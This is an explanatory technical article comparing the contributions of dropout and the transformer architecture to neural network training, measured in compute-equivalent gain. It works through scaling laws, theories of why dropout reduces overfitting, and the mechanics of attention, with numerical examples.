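# The Transformer and Dropout: What Two Algorithmic Innovations Added to Neural Network Training, Compared with Scale

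## Gradient training, overfitting and how efficiency gains are measured

Dropout and the transformer are two innovations in the training and design of neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most current AI systems. Dropout, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at the University of Toronto introduced in 2012, switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each training step. The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, is a network design for sequences such as text, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it. Over about the same period, developers also greatly increased the computing power they used for training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that it grew roughly ten-million-fold within ten years. Comparing what dropout and the transformer added with the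 effect of simply using more computing power requires measuring both in the same unit.

### Gradient descent and the loss

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training searches for weights that make an error score, the loss, as low as possible. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this loss over many positions. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have had a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. At a loss of 3 it is about 20,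 so the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

The standard way to lower the loss is gradient descent. The network processes a batch of examples and the training program computes the loss. It then works backward from the output through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus, to find how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. This backward pass is backpropagation, and the resulting list of sensitivities is the gradient. Each weight w then takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

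w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If raising a weight by 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.002, the derivative is 2, and a learning rate of 0.01 lowers that weight by 0.02. The cycle then repeats with another batch. Kaplan and colleagues typically ran 250,000 steps per model, with about half a million tokens in each batch.

For a language model, the first and usually largest stage of this process is pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in modern AI only harness what this stage produces. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 study and now chief science officer at Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.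 Most of the evidence on the transformer therefore concerns loss. A loss is meaningful only relative to a particular text, since source code is easier to predict than poetry. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, could compare 13 OpenAI models because OpenAI had scored all of them on one fixed dataset held out of training.

### Overfitting

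Gradient descent lowers the loss on the training examples, but the goal is good performance on new ones. A network with many weights and few examples can overfit, which means it reaches a very low training loss by fitting accidental patterns in those examples. The loss on new text (the test loss) then stops falling and eventually rises, even as the training loss keeps going down.

Kaplan and colleagues studied when overfitting begins by training transformers of different sizes on fixed portions of a 22-billion-token collection of web text. Larger models always did better when text was plentiful, but on a small fixed portion the gains from size ran out and the models began to overfit. With the smallest portion, about 20 million tokens, one epoch (a full pass through the data) took only 40 weight updates, and overfitting appeared very early. On the full collection they saw no overfitting, except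 perhaps in the largest models, which had around 1.5 billion parameters. As a rule of thumb, they estimated that a model with N parameters needs at least about 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens to keep overfitting negligible. A model with a billion parameters would therefore need at least about 23 billion tokens, and one eight times larger would need roughly five times as much text. The exact figures are specific to their set-up, which used 10% dropout for every model without tuning that rate.

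Overfitting can be reduced by collecting more data, using a smaller network, stopping training when the test loss stops improving, or adding a technique such as dropout that makes it harder for the network to fit chance patterns in the training data. Language model developers came to rely on the supply of data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained on fewer tokens than their corpus contained, so their models did not see the same text repeatedly. When every batch is new, the training loss is a fair estimate of the test loss, and training mostly avoids the problem that dropout addresses.

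### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

Before 2017, the leading networks for text were recurrent. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and summarizes what it has read so far in a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each step, it computes a new hidden state from the previous one and the current token, using the same weights every time.

This design makes it hard to learn connections between distant words. To compute how token 1 affected an error at token 101, backpropagation multiplies a hundred step-to-step derivatives. These derivatives are matrices, but single numbers show the problem. If a typical factor is 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, and the weights receive almost no signal about the connection (a vanishing gradient). If it is 1.1, the product is nearly 14,000, and training becomes unstable (an exploding gradient).

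Recurrence also slows training. The state at position 500 depends on the state at position 499, so a chip with thousands of arithmetic units can process many sequences in parallel but must compute the states within each sequence one after another.

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to deal with the vanishing signal. It adds a second running list of numbers, the cell state. In the form that later became standard, the update is

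c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · u_t

where u_t is new content and the "gates" f_t and i_t are values between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old content stays, and the input gate i_t how much new content enters. Along this path the gradient shrinks only by the factor f_t. With a forget gate at 0.99, more than a third of the signal survives a hundred steps. The LSTM still reads one token after another, however, and its memory has limits. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but not the later ones. That could come from fading gradients, or from the difficulty of squeezing a long passage into a state of fixed size; their comparison does not separate the two.

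### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. For a language model with N parameters and D training tokens, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues derive the 6 by adding up the operations per token in the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, each of the N parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many, another 4N. They leave out the attention operations whose number grows with the length of the text, since these are few when the network is wide relative to that length.

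Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A machine performing 10^15 operations per second would need almost 19 years. The rule of multiplying parameters by tokens by 6 is approximate. For Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, while Hoffmann and colleagues report 5.76 × 10^23.

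Compute in this sense is the number of operations, not the hours they take. If two networks need the same number of operations, C is the same for both, even if one keeps the chips busy and the other leaves them idle. Comparisons in FLOP therefore leave out one practical advantage of the transformer, which is that it can process all positions of a training text at once.

### Scaling laws

When researchers train many models on different budgets, the losses fall along a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 transformers and fitted their losses with three terms, which come out, with the constants that Gundlach and colleagues list, as

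L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an ideal predictor because the text itself is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the term with D is the loss added by the finite amount of training. For Chinchilla the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. For Gopher it gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. Gopher's loss is higher, even though it was four times larger and had a similar compute budget, because it was trained on too little text.

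For any budget, some split between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains why the best split stays near 20 tokens per parameter: the exponents on N and D are almost equal, so the ratio hardly changes as budgets grow. If developers always choose the best split, the loss depends on compute alone:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

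E is the irreducible loss, A is a constant, and α is the scaling exponent. In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, α is about 0.154. At that value, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss, L − E, and halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that, because the exponents are small, a huge increase in compute may reduce loss only modestly.

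These formulas summarize data, and their constants vary from fit to fit. Nobody can observe E directly. The published fits on web text that Gundlach and colleagues collect mostly put it between 1.7 and 2.0, and they use 1.9. Kaplan and colleagues left E out and got a compute exponent of 0.050, which is not comparable with 0.154, because a curve that has to approach zero looks flatter than one that only has to approach 1.69. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that a common formula for loss in terms of N and D is easy to interpret but lacks theoretical support and often fits significantly worse than other methods. This matters little within the range of the experiments, but a great deal when someone extends the curve to budgets thousands of times larger.

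### Compute-equivalent gain

With scaling laws, researchers can express improvements in a common unit, compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement as the factor by which training compute would have to increase to have the same effect. To measure it, one trains a model with the new method using compute C and estimates the compute C′ that the old method would need to match its performance. The gain is C′/C. If the new method reaches at 10^19 FLOP what the old one reached at 10^20, the gain is 10. Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to techniques that developers add after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, and they warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark need not be worth five times the compute overall. The warning also applies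 to pretraining loss, but less strongly, because pretraining loss is a broader measure.

Whether one number is enough depends on the shape of the two loss curves. Plot L − E against C with both axes logarithmic, and each scaling law becomes a straight line with slope −α. If old and new methods have the same exponent, the lines are parallel. The new line lies a fixed distance to the left of the old one, and on a logarithmic axis a fixed distance is a fixed ratio, so the gain is the same at every budget. If the new method has the larger exponent, its line is steeper and the gap widens with compute. For this case Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function f(C): the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. Setting the two laws equal gives

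f(C) = (A_old/A_new)^(1/α_new) · C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and C drops out. The table uses invented numbers in which both new methods have a gain of 10 at 10^20 FLOP. The steeper new method has an exponent of 0.100, compared with 0.075 for the old method.

| Compute with old method (FLOP) | Gain, parallel lines | Gain, steeper new line |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 10 | 1 |
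| 10^18 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 10^20 | 10 | 10 |
| 10^22 | 10 | 32 |
| 10^24 | 10 | 100 |

Someone who tested the steeper method only at 10^16 FLOP would conclude that it was useless. The exponents are plausible, because Gundlach and colleagues fitted 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. An innovation whose gain changes with compute in this way is scale-dependent.

When the lines are not parallel, "the gain at 10^20 FLOP" is ambiguous. Gundlach and colleagues fix the old method's budget, which gives the gain of 10 in the table. Davidson and colleagues fix the new method's budget. A model trained with the new, steeper method on 10^20 FLOP matches one trained with the old method on about 2.2 × 10^21, so by their definition the gain is about 22.

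The same choice arises when researchers estimate algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed for a given performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main estimate that progress shifts the line relating capability to compute, and leaves changes in the line's slope for future work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, says such estimates usually include gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. It also describes a convenient measure called effective compute, which is the compute budget multiplied by the efficiency gain. A tenfold gain on an unchanged budget then counts the same as a tenfold budget with the old method. Gundlach and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the training budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a tenfold gain is equivalent to about 20 months of budget growth.

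Dropout's gain is harder to express in this unit than the transformer's. When data is scarce and the old method overfits, extra compute may never bring it up to the performance of a network with dropout. Then no budget C′ exists, and the gain is undefined, or loosely speaking infinite. When every training example is new, there is little overfitting to prevent, and switching off units could even slow training, which would put the gain below 1. Dropout's gain must therefore be reported with the amount of data, and the transformer's with the compute budget.

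## How dropout works and the theories of why it helps

Each unit in a layer of a neural network computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, usually applies a fixed nonlinear function, and passes the result up. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) proposed dropout, which omits a random half of the hidden units, those between input and output, each time the network processes a training example. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) described the method more fully in *Dropout*.

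### The algorithm

With a dropout rate of q, a training step goes as follows:

1. For each example in the batch and each unit in the layer, draw a 1 with probability 1 − q or a 0 with probability q. These numbers form the mask.
2. Multiply each unit's output by its number in the mask, which sets the dropped units to zero.
3. Divide the surviving outputs by 1 − q.
4. Finish the forward pass and compute the loss.
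5. Run backpropagation through the same reduced network. The weights into and out of a dropped unit receive a gradient of zero from that example.
6. Average the gradients over the batch, update the weights, and draw new masks for the next batch.

At test time the full network runs with no mask and no rescaling. This works because step 3 rescales the surviving units during training. A unit with output h contributes h/(1 − q) with probability 1 − q and nothing otherwise, which averages to h, so the next layer receives the same average input in training as in testing. The original version of dropout multiplied the weights by 1 − q at test time instead of rescaling the surviving units during training. Srivastava and colleagues note that the two versions are equivalent if the learning rate and initial weights are scaled to match.

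Suppose four hidden units feed one output unit, which adds up its weighted inputs. The target is 0.5, the loss is the squared error, the dropout rate is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. The mask happens to keep units 1 and 2.

| Unit | Output | Mask | Rescaled output | Weight | Contribution | Gradient | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.96 |
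| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The contributions add up to 1.0, so the loss is (1.0 − 0.5)² = 0.25. The gradient for each weight is 2 × (1.0 − 0.5) times the rescaled output. The update changes the full network's output from 0.6 to 0.52. With the original weights, the 16 possible masks give outputs from −0.4 to 1.6, but their average is 0.6, the same as the full network's output.

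### Breaking up co-adaptation

In "Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors," Hinton and colleagues proposed that dropout helps by keeping units from relying on particular other units. Gradient descent adjusts each weight given what all the other units are currently doing, so a unit can come to correct the mistakes of specific others, which can cause overfitting. Dropout makes this reliance less useful by randomly removing units during training. At a rate of 0.5, a group of five units stays intact in one draw out of 32 on average, and a group of twenty in about one out of a million. Each unit therefore has to be useful alongside many different random selections of other units.

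Srivastava and colleagues provided early visual evidence for this by training two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Single units in the network trained with dropout responded to edges, strokes and spots, while those in the network trained without it did not seem to detect anything meaningful. But the two networks reconstructed test images about equally well, so the comparison shows that dropout changes what units learn, not that this change lowers the error.

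*Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) calculates dropout's effect on a "student" network that learns from the answers of a fixed "teacher" network, with random noise added to the answers. In the simplest case, the student has two hidden units and the teacher has one. Each student unit's weights then have a part that matches the teacher and a random part picked up from the noise. The errors from the random parts add up if both units pick up the same one, but partly cancel if the two are unrelated. Units that always train on the same examples tend to pick up similar noise. With a dropout rate of 0.32, the random parts were less correlated and the student's error was substantially lower, even though each unit matched the teacher less well because it had received fewer updates.

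*Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (Helmbold and Long, 2016) also provides evidence against a simple version of this account. It studies networks of rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and proves that dropout can produce negative weights even when the correct answer is just the sum of the inputs. Some units then subtract from what others contribute, which is arguably a form of co-adaptation. Dropout therefore seems to create some kinds of dependence between units while discouraging others.

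### Averaging many subnetworks

A network with n units that dropout can remove contains 2^n subnetworks, one for each choice of which units to remove. Training with dropout can be seen as training all of these subnetworks, although the vast majority are never sampled and learn only through the weights they share with those that are. Averaging the predictions of many different models usually reduces error because their mistakes partly cancel. Using the full network at test time approximates that average with much less computation.

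Baldi and Sadowski (2013), in *Understanding Dropout*, worked out how good a substitute it is. If all units are linear, it is exact: the full network gives the arithmetic mean of all the subnetworks' outputs. For a single logistic unit, which turns its total input s into a probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), the full network gives an exact average of another kind. The odds against the answer, (1 − probability)/probability, equal e^(−s). Taking the geometric mean of these odds over all masks, with P_k the probability of mask k and s_k the unit's input under it, gives

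Π_k (e^(−s_k))^(P_k) = e^(−Σ_k P_k s_k)

The exponent on the right is the average input, which the full network computes. Suppose two equally likely subnetworks give inputs of 0 and 2. Their probabilities are 0.50 and 0.88, and the arithmetic mean is 0.69. The full network has an input of 1 and gives 0.73, the normalized geometric mean. Hinton and colleagues had stated the same result for networks with one hidden layer and a softmax output, which spreads probability over several classes.

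With more layers, the result is only approximate. Each nonlinear unit receives inputs that differ between subnetworks, and its average output generally differs from its output for the average input. Baldi and Sadowski showed that the error stays small when a unit's output varies little from mask to mask. In a network with four hidden layers, they estimated the true averages from 10,000 random masks and found that the error grew very slowly from layer to layer.

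*An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2013) examined the test-time shortcut of running the full network once instead of averaging the predictions of all its subnetworks. It used networks with only 20 hidden units, so the geometric mean could be computed exactly by running all 1,048,576 dropout masks. Across seven classification tasks, test error did not differ significantly between the full network and the exact mean, so the shortcut works well, at least in small networks.

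To test whether averaging explains why dropout helps, Warde-Farley and colleagues trained 360 separate networks, each with its own fixed mask and weights, and averaged their predictions. This ensemble misclassified 1.66% of MNIST test images, while a single network trained with dropout misclassified 1.06%. Sharing weights across masks, as dropout does, apparently helps in a way that averaging alone does not. However, the comparison favored dropout because the separate networks used training settings tuned for dropout, and because 360 is a tiny fraction of the 2^n masks possible when n units can be dropped.

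### An adaptive weight penalty

For linear regression, one can calculate exactly what dropout does to the training objective. The model predicts y_i from features x_i1, x_i2 and so on, as the sum Σ_j w_j x_ij. Applying dropout to the features gives the noisy prediction

ŷ_i = Σ_j w_j x_ij m_ij/(1 − q)

where m_ij is 1 with probability 1 − q and 0 otherwise. Since m_ij averages 1 − q, the mean of ŷ_i is the ordinary prediction. The variance of m_ij is q(1 − q), so the variance of m_ij/(1 − q) is q(1 − q)/(1 − q)², or q/(1 − q). The draws are independent, so their variances add up:

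Var(ŷ_i) = q/(1 − q) · Σ_j w_j² x_ij²

The expected squared error of any random prediction is the squared error of its mean plus its variance. Summing over the examples gives

E[Σ_i (y_i − ŷ_i)²] = Σ_i (y_i − Σ_j w_j x_ij)² + q/(1 − q) · Σ_j w_j² Σ_i x_ij²

On average, then, dropout minimizes the ordinary squared error plus a penalty on large weights. In the worked example, the full network's squared error before the update is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.26, so the average loss over the 16 masks is 0.27. The factor q/(1 − q) is 0.11 at a dropout rate of 0.1, 1 at 0.5 and 4 at 0.8.

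The penalty resembles weight decay, an older technique that adds a constant times Σ_j w_j² to the loss, but dropout scales each weight's penalty by the size of its feature. Measuring a length in centimeters instead of meters therefore doesn't change the penalty, because the smaller weight offsets the larger feature.

The penalty also grows with the number of examples, so more data does not weaken its effect. With a single feature, the best weight under dropout is exactly 1 − q times the best weight without it, however many examples there are. At a rate of 0.5, this halves the prediction. Spreading the weight over many features reduces the shrinkage, and ten identical features together reach 91% of the prediction made without dropout. This gives co-adaptation a more precise meaning in the linear case, where dropout penalizes heavy reliance on any one input.

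The same calculation helps explain another experiment by Warde-Farley and colleagues. They kept dropout's random masks but trained each subnetwork to improve the whole ensemble's prediction instead of its own. The networks then did only about as well as with plain gradient descent. In the linear case, scoring the average prediction removes the variance term, and with it the whole penalty. Dropout's benefit therefore depends on training each masked network to answer correctly on its own, not just on the random masks.

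Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended the analysis to logistic regression, which predicts the probability p_i of a yes-or-no outcome. The penalty is then approximately

½ · q/(1 − q) · Σ_i Σ_j p_i(1 − p_i) x_ij² w_j²

The factor p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.25 when the predicted probability is 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. A feature that is usually zero, such as a rare word in text classification, adds nothing to the penalty in most examples. If the model's predictions are confident in the few examples where the feature appears, the feature can have a large weight while adding little to the penalty. In a simulation with 50 rare, useful features and 1,000 useless ones that were always active, dropout correctly classified 73% of the test cases containing a useful feature, compared with 66% for weight decay. Over all test cases, most of which contained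 more noise than signal, the accuracies were 55% and 53%. Wager and colleagues add that the rare feature has to work together with other features to make the prediction confident, so here dropout actually encourages a kind of co-adaptation.

Describing dropout as a form of weight decay is accurate for linear regression but misleading for the deep networks in which people use it. Helmbold and Long define the dropout penalty as the average loss under dropout minus the loss of the full network, and show that in deep networks it can be negative. In their example, the correct answer is 8 and the full network outputs 0, for a squared error of 64. Some masks remove units that were canceling each other, which brings the output closer to 8, and the average loss under dropout is 54. The penalty can also depend on the correct answers, and it does not always rise with the dropout rate. In some cases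 it grows exponentially with depth, while the weight-decay penalty grows linearly.

### Approximate Bayesian inference

Ordinary training produces one set of weights. A Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights, called the posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data and agree with prior assumptions. It averages predictions over this distribution, which limits overfitting because no prediction depends on a single set of weights. The exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, so variational inference approximates the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, usually measuring closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

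Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that training with dropout is a form of approximate Bayesian inference. In their account, training searches a family of distributions over the network's weights for the one closest, by KL divergence, to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to functions. In each of these distributions, the weights leaving a unit either all have their learned values or are all zero, as in a dropout mask. Minimizing an approximation of the KL divergence then gives the usual training loss with dropout plus weight decay.

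The argument led to a practical method, Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps the masks on at test time, runs the network many times and uses the spread of its predictions to measure uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani tried it on atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa. For a point far beyond the training data, a standard dropout network predicted an implausible value with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout also predicted an implausible value, but the wide spread of its predictions indicated high uncertainty.

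Ghahramani also co-wrote one of the main objections. In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) point out that the KL divergence between dropout's distribution and the true posterior is undefined, because dropout's distribution puts all its probability on a set of weights so thin, like a line in a plane, that the posterior gives it zero probability. They show that earlier workarounds amount to minimizing a different quantity, which they call quasi-KL.

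Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, conclude that MC dropout is essentially non-Bayesian. In a test model with ten weights, dropout allowed only 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of weights and gave the true model zero probability because it was not among them. Dropout's distribution over the weights always has many separate peaks, even when the true posterior has one. Users choose the dropout rate by hand, often to maximize accuracy. At a fixed rate, a weight's spread relative to its learned value stays the same as data accumulates, whereas a posterior normally narrows.

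These objections concern the interpretation more than the usefulness of the method. However, a review, *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025), lists poor calibration among the limitations of the uncertainty estimates. Srivastava and colleagues also compared dropout with a true Bayesian network on a small genetics dataset, and the Bayesian network did better. The Bayesian account has produced useful methods, but it only weakly explains why dropout reduces overfitting.

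### When dropout should help, and what it costs

These explanations differ but have similar implications for when to use dropout. It should help when a network has many parameters relative to its data and is prone to overfitting, and help less as the amount of data grows. It can also fail when the dataset is tiny, because a large network can memorize the data despite the masks. Srivastava and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" of dataset sizes for any given network and dropout rate.

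Dropout still slows training when it no longer helps. Each step follows the gradient of a random subnetwork rather than that of the final network, so the updates are noisier. Srivastava and colleagues report that a dropout network typically takes two to three times as long to train as a standard network of the same design. If it only matched the standard network's performance, its compute-equivalent gain would be between a third and a half.

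Dropout also reduces a network's capacity. If a standard network works best with n units in a layer, Srivastava et al. recommend using at least n/(1 − q) units with dropout, where q is the dropout rate. At a rate of 0.5, that is twice as many units. Doubling the width of two neighboring layers quadruples both the number of weights between them and the compute those weights need per example. Mori and Mignacco found that in their two-layer model with a small learning rate, the student network's units never specialized in different parts of the task when the dropout rate was above a certain threshold.

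Dropout can help even when data is abundant. In Mori and Mignacco's model, the student network trains on a new example at every step, yet dropout still helped when the labels were noisy. The best dropout rate rose with the noise and was close to zero when there was none. Text is also partly unpredictable, so we cannot tell from theory alone whether dropout hurts a language model that trains on each passage once.

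Theory also offers little help in choosing a dropout rate for a deep network or predicting the size of the gain, which therefore has to be measured by experiment. The exact results are for linear models, single units and networks with one hidden layer, and many of them average over all masks, while actual training uses one random mask per example. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) notes that little theory exists for gradient descent combined with dropout, even though nearly everyone who uses dropout trains this way.

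## How the transformer works and the theories of why it trains well

Unlike dropout, which changes only how a network trains, the transformer is a different network design. It does not read a sequence one step at a time, as an LSTM does. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with one stack of layers (the encoder) to read the source sentence and another (the decoder) to write the translation. Most language models now keep only a decoder stack. Each block in that stack has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

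### From tokens to vectors

Given a text of three tokens, "the", "cat" and "slept", the model looks up a learned vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In the smaller 2017 model, each vector had 512 numbers. The model then adds to each vector a second one that depends only on the token's position, because attention alone takes almost no account of word order. Without position information, a single attention layer would give "slept" the same output if "the" and "cat" swapped places.

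Vaswani and colleagues built the position vectors from sine and cosine waves of many wavelengths. For position pos, entry 2i is

sin(pos/10000^(2i/512))

and the next entry is the cosine of the same quantity. They chose waves because the vector for a position k tokens further on is then a simple linear function of the current one, which should make relative positions easy to learn. Newer models often use rotary encodings instead, which rotate the queries and keys described below by an angle that grows with position.

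### Attention for three tokens

The attention layer multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The better a position's query matches another position's key, the more of that other position's value it receives. With one row per position in the matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of each query and key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the row's total.

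A language model also needs a causal mask. Without it, the position that predicts "slept" could attend to "slept" itself. The mask sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

Here is the full calculation with invented two-dimensional vectors:

| Token | Query | Key | Value | Dot products with the keys | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
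| the | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0, masked, masked | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| cat | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 1, 2, masked | 0.330, 0.670, 0 | (0.33, 1.34) |
| slept | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0, 4, 2 | 0.045, 0.768, 0.187 | (0.23, 1.72) |

For "slept", the dot products are 0, 4 and 2. Dividing by √2 gives 0, 2.83 and 1.41, and the exponentials of these are 1, 16.9 and 4.1, which add up to 22.0. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives weights of 0.045, 0.768 and 0.187, so most of the weight is on "cat". The output is 0.045 × (1, 0) + 0.768 × (0, 2) + 0.187 × (1, 1), or about (0.23, 1.72).

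Dividing by √d keeps the scores small enough for gradients to pass through the softmax. If the numbers in the queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, a dot product is the sum of d products, so its variance is d and its typical size is √d. The 2017 models used d = 64, which gives a typical size of 8. If one of two scores is 8 higher than the other, the softmax gives it 99.97% of the weight. The derivative of a weight a with respect to its score is a(1 − a), here about 0.0003, so very little gradient reaches the query and key. Dividing the scores by 8 reduces the gap to 1, so the weights are 73% and 27%, and a(1 − a) is 0.20. The division also makes the gradient 8 times smaller during backpropagation, but the gradient that reaches the query is still about 70 times as large as it was without scaling. Vaswani and colleagues only suspected that this was why unscaled dot products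 worked poorly with long vectors.

One set of weights gives each position one average, which can blur information from different places. The 2017 design therefore runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. The smaller model had eight, each with its own matrices and with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers. The layer joins the eight outputs into a vector of 512 numbers and multiplies it by one more learned matrix. Since 8 × 64 = 512, the eight heads take about as much computation as a single head of full width.

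### The rest of the block

The feed-forward network applies the same two matrices at every position:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

In the smaller model, the feed-forward layer expands 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. It has about 2.1 million weights, compared with about 1.0 million in the attention layer, so about two-thirds of the block's weights are outside the attention layer.

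Around each of the two parts there is a residual connection, which adds the part's input x to its output f(x). The block also applies layer normalization, which subtracts a vector's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

LayerNorm(v) = γ(v − μ)/σ + β

With γ = 1 and β = 0, the vector (1, 3, 5, 7) becomes (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34).

After the last block, another matrix turns each position's vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because of the mask, a single pass over n tokens yields n predictions to learn from. For example, the model predicts "cat" from "the" and "slept" from "the cat".

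### Older parts that make the design trainable

Much of this block existed before 2017. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to a recurrent translation model in 2014, the same year Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced the Adam optimizer. Residual connections date from 2015 and layer normalization from 2016. Other researchers had also tried self-attention, in which the positions of a text attend to each other, but mostly alongside recurrence. The transformer's new steps were scaling the dot products, using multiple heads and removing recurrence.

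The transformer's older parts, such as residual connections, matter a great deal. *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2017), which predates the transformer, notes that residual connections had already substantially improved the training of very deep networks. It argues that they do so partly by removing places on the loss surface where learning slows down, for instance because two units duplicate each other.

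In a transformer, residual connections also help keep the vectors at different positions distinct. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that in a stack of attention layers alone, all positions converge on the same vector. Averaging makes the vectors more alike, and more similar vectors produce more uniform attention weights, which make the next layer's averaging even stronger. Under the conditions of the proof, the remaining difference between positions is roughly cubed at every layer. Ignoring constant factors, a difference of 0.5 would shrink to 0.125, then to 0.002, then to less than 0.00000001. Feed-forward networks slow this convergence, and layer normalization does nothing to stop it. Residual connections can prevent it entirely because they let each vector bypass the attention layers.

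The original transformer was also hard to train. It normalized after each residual addition, computing LayerNorm(x + f(x)), where f is a sublayer. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed in a simplified model that this order produces large gradients near the output when training begins. Vaswani and colleagues had used warm-up to make training work, raising the learning rate gradually over the first 4,000 steps. When Xiong and colleagues left out warm-up on a German–English task, the translation score fell from about 34 to 8.45. Normalizing the input to each sublayer instead, as in x + f(LayerNorm(x)), kept the gradients moderate and made warm-up unnecessary. Current transformers generally use this order.

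The role of the optimizer is more disputed. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so each weight has its own effective learning rate. Transformers usually train much better with Adam than with plain gradient descent. *Why Transformers Need Adam* (2024) links this gap to the loss curving far more sharply in some groups of weights than in others, so that no single learning rate suits them all. Consistent with this, *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) reports that plain gradient descent does about as well as Adam on convolutional networks, whose groups of weights are more alike.

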